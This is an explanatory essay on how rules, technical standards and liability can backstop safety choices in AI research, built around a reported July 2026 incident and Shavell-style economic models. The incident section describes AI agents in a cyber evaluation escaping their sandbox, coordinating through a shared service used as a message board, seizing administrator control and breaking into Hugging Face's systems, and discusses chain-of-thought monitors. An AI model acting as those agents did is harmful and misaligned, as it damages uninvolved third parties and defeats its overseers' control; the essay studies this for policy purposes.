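# Rules, standards and liability as backstops for safety choices in AI research

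## Safety choices in AI research and the law behind them

A safety choice in artificial intelligence research is a decision by a researcher or developer that changes the risk their work poses to other people. Some safety choices concern the finished product, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse. Many come much earlier, such as how tightly to isolate a test, whether to continue a training run that has produced odd results, and who inside the company may use an unreleased model. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said these laboratories still "largely set their own rules" for managing such risks.

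Rules set in advance, technical standards, and liability after harm can act as legal backstops, which limit harm when the developer's own choices fall short.

### The stages of development

An experiment is a small trial of an idea, such as a new training method on a modest model. The safety choices here are mostly about what to try and on which machines. In a training run, the developer adjusts a model on large amounts of data and then, during reinforcement learning, sets it tasks and rewards success. Someone has to decide whether those tasks include internet access, who monitors the run, and what would justify stopping it. An evaluation tests what the model can do, and the developer often runs it with some protections off. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets access. Release makes the model available to outsiders.

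The order is not strict, since developers evaluate models during training and never release some of them. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). OpenAI now holds that frontier models should be trained without any live internet access.

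### The three backstops

A chemistry laboratory next to a row of houses gives a plain example of each mechanism.

An ex ante rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce before any harm has occurred. For example, a town may forbid anyone to store more than a fixed quantity of solvent without a permit, and an inspector can fine a laboratory that breaks this rule even if there has been no fire.

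A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to do, test or document something. For example, engineers write down how to measure the airflow of a fume cupboard, and laboratories follow that method. Following a standard is voluntary unless the law requires it, such as through a condition in a permit.

Ex post liability is a legal duty to answer for harm after it has happened, usually by paying damages. If a fire spreads from a laboratory to a neighbour's house, the neighbour can sue.

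Rules, standards and liability all depend on people outside the laboratory knowing what happens inside it. An inspector needs to know what is in the store room, and a neighbour needs to know where the fire started. In AI research, such information can take a long time to reach outsiders.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can run programs and work through a task in many steps.) OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside account the same day with help from Redwood Research, another research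 group.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran it to learn how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need before release. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and an internal research model of comparable scale that it never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed.

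OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. It also left out the production instructions that limit what a model does and the automatic review of risky actions. Switching off the classifiers is hard to avoid in this kind of work, because if a model refuses a task, the test can't measure whether it could do it. The lack of chain-of-thought monitors is harder to explain, since these programs, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, can run without interfering with the test. OpenAI already applied them to many training runs and most internal coding use, but not to these evaluations. The main remaining protection was the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in this case, apart from one another.

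The sandbox had shown signs of leaking two months earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first signs to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

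A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. OpenAI reported that weakness to the software's maker on 6 July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating on any scale. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, on repaired infrastructure but still without the monitors.

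By the next day agents were online again. In the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Setting agents to work for very long periods on problems without a solution, with no safe way to give up, was also a safety choice, though probably nobody saw it as one at the time.

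Hugging Face suffered most. Agents ran code on 41 production workers of its dataset service, obtained credentials for its production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Others outside OpenAI had smaller losses. Agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, though Modal confirmed that the platform itself was intact. They also used an account at another, unnamed company to store material. OpenAI's research systems were also damaged, but the company reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

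Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about separate activity, in which agents were attacking its internal network. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and it then told Hugging Face. Until then, Hugging Face had no way of knowing whom to hold responsible, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents had done it. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

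OpenAI then shut off ExploitGym, reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down by 23 July, and ended training and use of the model itself and its derivatives on 25 July. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, one of the measures described in its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the August reports came out.

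There is outside confirmation of what these accounts say about the agents' conduct, but not of what they say about the human decisions. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI tools. It took no fee, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and the team stated that the report marks every removal important to its conclusions. OpenAI also set the scope, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described as narrow. It excluded the events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The account of who knew what in May, and why the run continued on 27 June, therefore rests on OpenAI's word. The wording of that account also varies. The summary says some early signals "should have" led to a faster response,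 while the technical report says "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

### Why good intentions leave a gap

Nothing in either report suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant harm or was indifferent to it. The evaluation was meant to make models safer. But good intentions are not enough to prevent harm, partly because of what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

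A developer that counts only its own losses can leave out a precaution that is worth taking when everyone's losses are counted. Suppose a precaution costs the developer *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *p*. The accident would do harm worth *H*, and the developer would bear a fraction *s* of that harm in repairs, lost time and reputation. The precaution is worth taking for everyone together when *c* is less than *pH*, but for the developer alone only when *c* is less than *spH*. As an invented example, suppose the harm is $100 million, the reduction in probability is 5 percentage points and the developer's share is 20%. The precaution is then worth $5 million to everyone together and $1 million to the developer, so a developer that counts only its own losses will leave it out if it costs $3 million.

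Real developers consider more than their own finances, and concern for strangers has the same effect as a larger *s*. But that concern has to outweigh costs that are immediate and certain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI wrote that the hardening work after the incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

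Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July incident with the new monitors running, which suggests what that money would have bought at the time. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind, so the replay overstates how well they work. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

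Externality seems to explain only part of the incident. OpenAI has not said that cost was a consideration on 27 June or 7 July, and the staff involved seem to have misjudged the danger rather than weighed it and passed it on to others. The design of the test environment is a clearer example of externality. OpenAI says its controls "balanced security and utility" given its understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI gained the utility, while Hugging Face bore much of the risk and had no say in the balance.

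Competition has the same effect. A laboratory that pauses loses time whether or not its rivals pause too, and if they continue, the dangerous system may be built anyway. This is a collective action problem, because every laboratory might prefer that all slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that international standards would help to solve such problems, and Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A company that asks for rules binding on everyone may also have commercial reasons. A laboratory can still resist the pressure to continue. OpenAI paused on its own in the summer of 2026 and later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, though its rivals were under no obligation to do the same.

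### Company safety frameworks as the first line of defence

Before any law applies, the main check on a safety choice is usually the developer's own written policy. In most of these policies, the company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and states what it will do when a model crosses one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such policies, lists shared features that include a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections are ready, and an intention to update the policy over time.

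OpenAI published its version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 as a "living document". The second edition, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release and appropriate security controls during development. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. At that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

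The framework is unusually strict about research for a private policy, but it did little to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the Critical rule did not apply, and the damage in July was far below the framework's definition of severe harm.

The rule was first seriously tested a few weeks later, on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the July attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. A company's own rule slowed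 research before Astra had hurt anyone, which is good evidence that such rules can work.

OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. That may be a fair reading of the framework's call for a halt, if the new controls meet the Critical standard, but no outside body had the power to decide. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin found that OpenAI was rewriting it in mid-August 2026, after Astra had come close to that level.

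OpenAI had already made substantial changes in the 2025 edition. It removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks, saying the category did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also added a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI does so, it must say so publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

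Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The freedom to revise lets developers respond quickly. Within weeks of the July incident, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also told responders to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. Few legislatures could have written such rules that quickly, or corrected them as quickly if they turned out badly. By late September the company was arguing in *Towards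 safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A company can change nearly everything in its own policy: which risks count, where the thresholds lie, what happens when a model crosses one, who signs off, and whether a competitor's behaviour is an excuse. If a statute fixed those terms, the company could lobby for an amendment or argue in court for a narrow reading. Until it succeeded, the duty would remain, along with any penalty for breaching it, and would also bind any competitors the statute covered.

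In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) alongside its older Preparedness Framework to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the new document, the company explains that it will keep the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI remains freest to drop those additional practices because the law does not require them.

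## When to regulate in advance and when to rely on liability

A legislature can influence safety choices by requiring certain conduct in advance, or by letting victims sue afterwards and leaving the choice of precautions to the developer. Economists long regarded these methods as substitutes, so a government would pick whichever suited the activity. Later work treats them as complements in many cases.

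Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about ordinary accidents and industrial hazards, but the considerations carry over to AI research fairly well. They favor different approaches for a frontier developer such as OpenAI and for a university group.

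### The four determinants applied to AI research

Liability leaves decisions about care to whoever runs the activity, so it works best when that party understands the danger better than an official would. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave the example of someone chopping down a tree in a back yard, where no authority could know much about the chance of the tree hitting the neighbour's garage. Other dangers, such as speeding past a school, are obvious to everyone, and a specialist agency may understand some technical dangers better than the people who create them.

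A frontier developer has nearly all the information about its own models, which favours liability, but it may not understand what that information shows. OpenAI had its agents' records and still misjudged what they were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. An agency that collected reports from several developers might notice a pattern that each of them had missed. A university group also knows its own experiment best, and university experiments vary so much that an official who wrote one rule for all of them would be guessing about most.

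Ability to pay matters because a court cannot collect more than a defendant has. Shavell mentions hotel fires, explosions and dam collapses as harms that can exceed the assets of those responsible. A frontier developer could probably pay for damage like that done at Hugging Face. Few companies could pay for what OpenAI's framework calls severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Individual academics can pay very little, but a university may be liable for its employees' actions, in which case its assets count too.

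The threat of a lawsuit is also weak if victims are unlikely to bring one. They may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may appear only after many years or be spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. Hugging Face learned from OpenAI who had broken in. If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. University groups usually publish their methods, so outsiders can see what they did. However, a published technique would mostly do harm when someone else used it, and a victim would probably sue that person first.

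Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to check conduct whether or not anything goes wrong, while a court examines it only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012) found that this gives negligence (liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care) an inherent cost advantage. The advantage is small where there are few developers and each could do great harm, since a few inspections cost little compared with that harm. It is much larger for university groups, because there are many of them and most are harmless.

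Liability therefore seems the better main tool for a typical university group. For a frontier developer, the choice depends on how large the possible harm is compared with what the company owns, and on whether victims could find out who caused it.

### A precaution worth taking that a firm would skip

Liability law helps determine *s*, the share of the harm that a developer bears in the earlier comparison of private and social benefit. As before, *c* is the cost of a precaution, *p* is how much it lowers the probability of an accident, and *H* is the size of the harm. Let *A* be the firm's assets and *q* the chance that someone sues successfully after an accident.

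Suppose that the firm considers only its own costs and has to pay for harm regardless of how careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. After an accident it loses *H* or *A*, whichever is smaller, and only if someone sues. The precaution is still worth taking for everyone together when *c* is less than *pH*, but for the firm only when

*c* < *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 million in expected harm, for a net gain to society of $30 million. But a firm with $3 billion in assets and an 80% chance of being sued would save only $12 million in expected liability (0.5% × 80% × $3 billion), so it skips the precaution.

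Most of the shortfall comes from the firm's limited assets, which reduce its expected saving from $50 million to $15 million. The chance of escaping suit accounts for the other $3 million. Even a rational, well-informed firm could make this choice. This is the judgment-proof problem, in which a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little financial reason to prevent it.

The cost of the precaution divided by the fall in the probability of an accident is $4 billion. Under liability, the firm has enough incentive to take the precaution only if it expects to pay more than this after an accident, allowing for the chance that it isn't sued. The table covers different values for the firm's assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

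| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Firm's expected saving | Does it take the $20 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 80% | $2 million | No |
| $3 billion | 80% | $12 million | No |
| $3 billion | 100% | $15 million | No |
| $6 billion | 80% | $24 million | Yes |
| $10 billion or more | 80% | $40 million | Yes |
| $10 billion or more | 30% | $15 million | No |

Making it easier to sue does not help with the $3 billion firm, because even a lawsuit that was certain to succeed could take only $3 billion. A firm's wealth does not help much either if victims can rarely prove who hurt them. Liability is enough for the same $3 billion firm when the harm is smaller. If a $20 million precaution cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 3% to 1%, it would reduce expected harm by $40 million and the firm's expected liability by $32 million, so the firm would take it.

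Shavell's 1983 model is more general. A party can spend any amount *x* on care, and *r*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending. Each extra dollar of care lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before. The party chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *r*(*x*) × *q* × min(*H*, *A*).

A party facing liability keeps spending on care until another dollar would reduce its expected payments by one dollar. Society would want it to continue until another dollar reduced expected harm by one dollar, which means spending more if the party might not be held liable (*q* is below 1) or its assets would not cover the harm (*A* is below *H*). Once the possible harm exceeds the party's assets, further increases don't affect its spending. A firm with $3 billion would spend the same amount on preventing a $100 billion disaster as a $3 billion one, if care reduced the chance of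 each by the same amount.

The result is better under negligence, because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Taking the precaution therefore removes all of its liability, not just part of it. In the example, a firm that skips the precaution has a 1% chance of an accident and an expected payment of $24 million. Taking the precaution costs $20 million and leaves nothing to pay, so the firm takes it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, showed that negligence can still lead firms to take care when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm they could cause. With these numbers, it does so for any firm with more than $2.5 billion.

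That depends on whether the court knows that the precaution existed, judges that it was worth its cost and establishes that the firm left it out. If the court also limits the firm's liability to accidents that the precaution would have prevented, the expected saving falls back to $12 million. Courts know a great deal about brakes and handrails but much less about monitors for AI agents, some of which developers introduced only after the July incident.

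Negligence liability also does little to control how often people carry out risky activities. Even with the precaution, the invented project leaves a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion harm, an expected loss of $50 million, and a careful firm does not have to pay any of it. If the project earned the firm $30 million after the cost of care, and nobody else benefited, the firm would go ahead and society would lose an expected $20 million. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay for the harm has to take the remaining risk into account. A permit requirement can work even if the firm cannot pay, because an official can refuse the permit.

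### Using a rule and liability together

A rule does not depend on the firm's assets or on anyone suing. If the law required the $20 million precaution as a condition of doing the work, the firm with $3 billion would have to take it. But whoever writes the rule may not know which firms need the precaution.

In Shavell's model, parties differ in how much harm their accidents would do. Each party knows how much harm it would do, but the regulator knows only the distribution across the population. The regulator therefore sets the same standard for everyone, and the best standard is the level of care that suits a party of average danger. Less dangerous parties then take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, more dangerous parties take more care, at least until the harm exceeds their assets, but they still take too little because they may escape payment.

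When regulation and liability both apply, each party has to meet the standard and may also have to pay damages. Some of the more dangerous parties exceed the standard because they worry about lawsuits. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which spares the less dangerous parties some unnecessary expense. The combination works better than either method alone as long as the threat of liability is imperfect but strong enough to make some parties exceed the standard.

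Shavell illustrated this with parties whose accidents would each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every thousand-dollar amount equally common. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard is to make everyone spend $86.12 on care. How much liability adds depends on assets and the chance of suit:

- If parties have $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, liability alone does better than regulation alone. Both together do better still, with a standard of $70 that affects only parties whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm. The rest already spend more.
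- With $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, liability alone still beats regulation alone. The best joint standard rises to $76 and affects parties up to about $31,000.
- With $60,000 and a 50% chance, regulation alone beats liability alone. The best joint standard goes back up to $86.12, everyone does exactly the minimum, and liability adds nothing to prevention.

These cut-offs depend on how quickly care reduces risk in the example, so they can't be applied precisely to AI, but the pattern is still useful. A lenient rule makes sense if liability will make dangerous parties take more care than the rule requires. If the possible harm is far beyond what they could pay, lawsuits cannot produce that extra care, and the rule has to be as strict as it would be without liability. Liability would still compensate some victims, but Shavell's model includes only the cost of care and the harm itself.

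In practice, regulators can improve on a single standard by dividing developers into classes with different duties, so that a university group training a small model need not face the same rule as a frontier developer. Within each class, however, the regulator still has to set rules for the average case, and two models of similar size can differ greatly in what they could do if they escaped.

Shavell also considered a case in which the harm included an extra amount that was the same for everyone and that only the regulator could see. In his example, parties with $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit expected this amount to be $10,000. When it was $10,000, the best joint standard was $70. When it was $20,000, the best standard rose to $81, because parties were underestimating the danger. When it was zero, they were already taking more than enough care, and the regulator did best to impose no standard.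 A public body that learned from incidents across the industry could have such knowledge. Shavell assumed that the regulator could not simply tell the parties what it knew, which may be too pessimistic. If it could warn them convincingly, it could rely more on liability and set a less strict rule.

Shavell acknowledged that the model leaves out administrative cost and that pressure from interest groups also shapes the choice between rules and liability in practice. A regulator influenced by the largest developers might set a standard that is too low for society or too expensive for smaller rivals.

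### Uncertainty about what a court will require

Uncertainty is another reason to combine regulation with liability, along with limited assets and missing lawsuits, as Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) found in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. In particular, if firms cannot predict the standard of care that a court will apply, negligence alone leads to the wrong amount of care, and an ex ante rule can correct the error.

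In the example of the $20 million precaution, suppose that the firm can now pay the full $10 billion and that victims always sue, but that the court understands so little of the technology that it finds the firm negligent 30% of the time, whatever the firm did. If the firm skips the precaution, it expects to pay 30% of $100 million, or $30 million. If it takes the precaution, it spends $20 million and still expects to pay 30% of $50 million, for a total of $35 million. Skipping the precaution is $5 million cheaper, even though the firm can pay in full and is always sued.

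Uncertainty can also lead to too much care. A firm that has already taken the precaution might still face a 40% chance that a court will find it negligent. An extra $10 million of paperwork would not make anyone safer, but it would cut that chance to 10%. The firm would spend the money because it would save $15 million in expected damages.

A mandatory minimum stops a firm from doing too little. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that the efficient minimum is lower than it would be if the rule had to work alone, because the prospect of damages still motivates firms to do more than the minimum. Shavell had reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), commenting on Kolstad and colleagues' paper in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, called the result a conjecture and completed the argument by adding a premise they described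 as mild. The gap in the proof was fairly small, so it does little to revive the view that rules and liability are substitutes.

This kind of uncertainty is likely to be high in AI research, where courts have little settled practice to compare a developer's conduct with. It should fall as courts decide cases and engineers agree on standards. Until then, even a developer that could pay for any accident may not know what the law expects of it.

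### Why compliance might protect a firm from suit

If a rule and liability both apply, a firm can follow the rule and still be found liable. Shavell described this as the general legal principle and thought it consistent with his model, in which the rule is only a minimum. A safe harbour instead gives legal protection to those who meet a stated standard.

*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) works out when such protection would be efficient. It starts from the observation that some activities benefit society more than they benefit the firm. An inventor, for example, rarely collects the full value of an invention. If the government cannot subsidise the activity, the prospect of paying damages may drive away firms that society would be better off keeping.

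In their model, some firms are unsafe and ought to take a precaution, while others are safe enough without it. A court can see whether a firm took the precaution but sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed it. Damages have to be high enough to make unsafe firms take the precaution, but because of the court's mistakes, safe firms sometimes have to pay them too.

Suppose a firm that skips the $20 million precaution has a 1% chance of an accident, and the court recognises an unsafe firm 80% of the time. Damages then have to be at least $2.5 billion to make the firm take the precaution, since 1% × 80% × $2.5 billion is $20 million. A safe firm with a 0.2% chance of an accident, which the court would wrongly call unsafe a quarter of the time, would expect to pay $1.25 million in damages. If its project would earn it only $1 million, it would give up the project, even if the project would be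 worth far more to other people.

A regulator can help by examining firms beforehand and reducing the liability of those it considers safe. This is useful even though the regulator makes mistakes, because a firm learns how much liability it faces before deciding whether to go ahead. The drawback is that an unsafe firm cleared by mistake has no financial reason to take precautions.

How much protection to give depends on what happens in those mistaken cases. Schwartzstein and Shleifer found that, where regulation helps at all, full immunity is best if the activity benefits society even when unsafe firms take no precautions. Otherwise, damages should be reduced but not removed. In the running example, an unsafe project without the precaution causes $100 million of expected harm. Full immunity is justified if the project is worth $300 million to society, but if it is worth only $60 million,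 some liability should remain to discourage unsafe firms from going ahead. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggested that immunity might suit vaccines and other medical products but could not be justified for aircraft maintenance.

The argument applies to much academic AI research. Published findings benefit many people who never pay for them, and most university projects would be worth doing even if they were done somewhat carelessly. But these projects also seldom cause lawsuits, and a regulator would have to spend money classifying them before it could protect them.

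The argument for a safe harbour is weaker for frontier development. A laboratory racing to release a model before its rivals may gain customers at their expense, so its private return could be higher than the return to society. In that case, there is no shortage of activity for a safe harbour to correct. It is also hard to claim that a training run with dangerous capabilities would be worthwhile without precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also set aside the judgment-proof problem. A frontier developer could not pay the largest claims, so it is already partly protected from them, and a safe harbour would add to that protection. How real safe harbours define compliance, which is discussed with technical standards, matters as much as whether they exist.

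### Unknown probabilities and irreversible harm

All of these models use probabilities that somebody knows. In the $10 billion example, the firm knows that the precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that an AI agent will escape from a particular test and cause a disaster.

Liability spares the state from having to estimate expected harm, since injurers pay for the harm that occurs, as Shavell (2011) pointed out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. But the firm still needs an estimate to decide how careful to be. If it believes that the precaution cuts the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it expects to save at most $10 million and skips the precaution, even if it could pay every claim in full. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026 seem to have misjudged the risk in this way, and larger damages would not have given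 them more information about what their agents were doing.

A regulator may know just as little about the probability, but it does not always need an exact figure. A $20 million precaution against a $10 billion harm is worth taking if it lowers the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. For a $100 billion harm, the threshold is 0.02 points. Officials may agree that a precaution clears such a threshold even if they disagree widely about how much it lowers the risk. This reasoning can be abused by imagining a disaster large enough to justify almost any precaution. It is more convincing when the precaution is cheap and evidence shows that it works. It is also of little use against a danger that nobody has thought of.

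Liability gives the right incentive only if damages equal the harm, which is a problem when the harm is irreversible, because money cannot replace a life. Shavell noted in his 2005 survey that courts find such losses hard to value, and that damages for death tend to follow lost earnings, which makes them low for children and the elderly. He suggested that fines paid to the state could make up the difference. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when people can affect their own exposure to a hazard but receive only partial compensation for death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

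In the models, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is also as bad as a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable for harms a society can absorb and repair. But many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk of a harm society could never recover from, and the required level of care would then be higher.

Liability also improves through experience, as developers learn from each case what courts expect and what can go wrong. This works for frequent, small accidents, but if the first case is a catastrophe, the lesson comes too late for the people harmed. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) applies the judgment-proof problem to AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend, and concludes in favor of efficient ex ante safety regulation. For harms beyond any developer's assets, this conclusion follows from Shavell's reasoning.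 For smaller harms it goes too far, because developers can pay for those and often know more than a regulator about how to prevent them.

A rule set in advance can also be wrong, and a strict one may delay research that would have made later systems safer. A government can relax the rule once the evidence improves, but it cannot recover the lost time. If a rule is too lenient and the harm is permanent, the government may have no chance to correct the mistake. Shavell argued for a low standard when regulation and liability are used together because liability would make the more dangerous parties exceed it. That argument is weakest when the possible harm is both permanent and too large for anyone to pay for.

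## Rules set in advance and what they require

A rule set in advance matters most when the possible harm is permanent or too large for the developer to pay for. The mildest such rules only require a developer to publish its safety policy, while the strictest let an authority order it to stop work on a model. California, New York and Illinois have chosen mostly mild rules for frontier developers, and members of Congress are considering stronger ones.

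### From disclosure to stop orders

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish its safety policy or a report on each new model. The authority can penalise a company that publishes nothing or something false, but the company still decides how safe to be. Disclosure affects that decision mainly through embarrassment, since employees, journalists and rivals can compare what the company wrote with what it did. A laboratory that has to describe how it isolates dangerous tests may isolate them better, or it may improve only the description, which takes less work.

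Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority about certain events within a fixed time. The authority can then compare reports from several companies and warn other companies. This duty affects what a laboratory does after something odd happens, such as whether it investigates and when it resumes work. However, if the deadline runs only from discovery, a careless company has a reason not to look closely.

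In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer's conduct matches its policy. The developer must open its records, and the authority can penalise it for refusing. Audits affect choices that outsiders would otherwise never see, such as whether staff switched on the monitors that the policy promised. An auditor who comes once a year will learn of many of those choices months after they were made.

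A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If the law requires one, the developer has to make the argument before it goes ahead, and an authority with that power can reject it. Before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, such a law would have required someone to explain in writing why the repairs were enough without monitors. The leaders of the response knew too little at that point to make the case well. OpenAI has since argued for documents of this kind in frontier training, but none of the three state laws requires them.

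Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to go ahead, and the authority can refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw it later. New York and Illinois have a registration requirement that resembles a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets the regulator reject it on safety grounds.

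A stop order makes a developer halt training, release or use that is already under way. It is the most direct way to deal with a developer that has decided to continue. The US government did something similar without an AI safety statute in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic attributed the suspension to export controls. Access to two models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions.

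### Broad principles or specific rules

Any of these instruments can be based on a broad principle or a specific rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. A rule might specify the exact protocol a developer must follow when testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Most requirements fall between the two.

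The choice between rules and principles determines who works out what is safe. The regulator does this in advance when it writes a rule, so the developer only has to comply, whereas under a principle the developer works it out and the regulator later judges whether the answer was good enough. Rules are more predictable and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit cases where the regulator doesn't know which conduct would be best, though they cost more to enforce.

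The July incident illustrates both problems. If the law had only required OpenAI to contain its agents adequately, the company would probably have believed it was complying, since it thought its controls balanced security and utility. It could not have believed that under a rule requiring chain-of-thought monitors on every cyber evaluation, and an inspector could have checked for the monitors in minutes. But few legislators would have thought of such a rule before the incident.

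Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for most requirements, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Rules should become more common as knowledge improves. They base this on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
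- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

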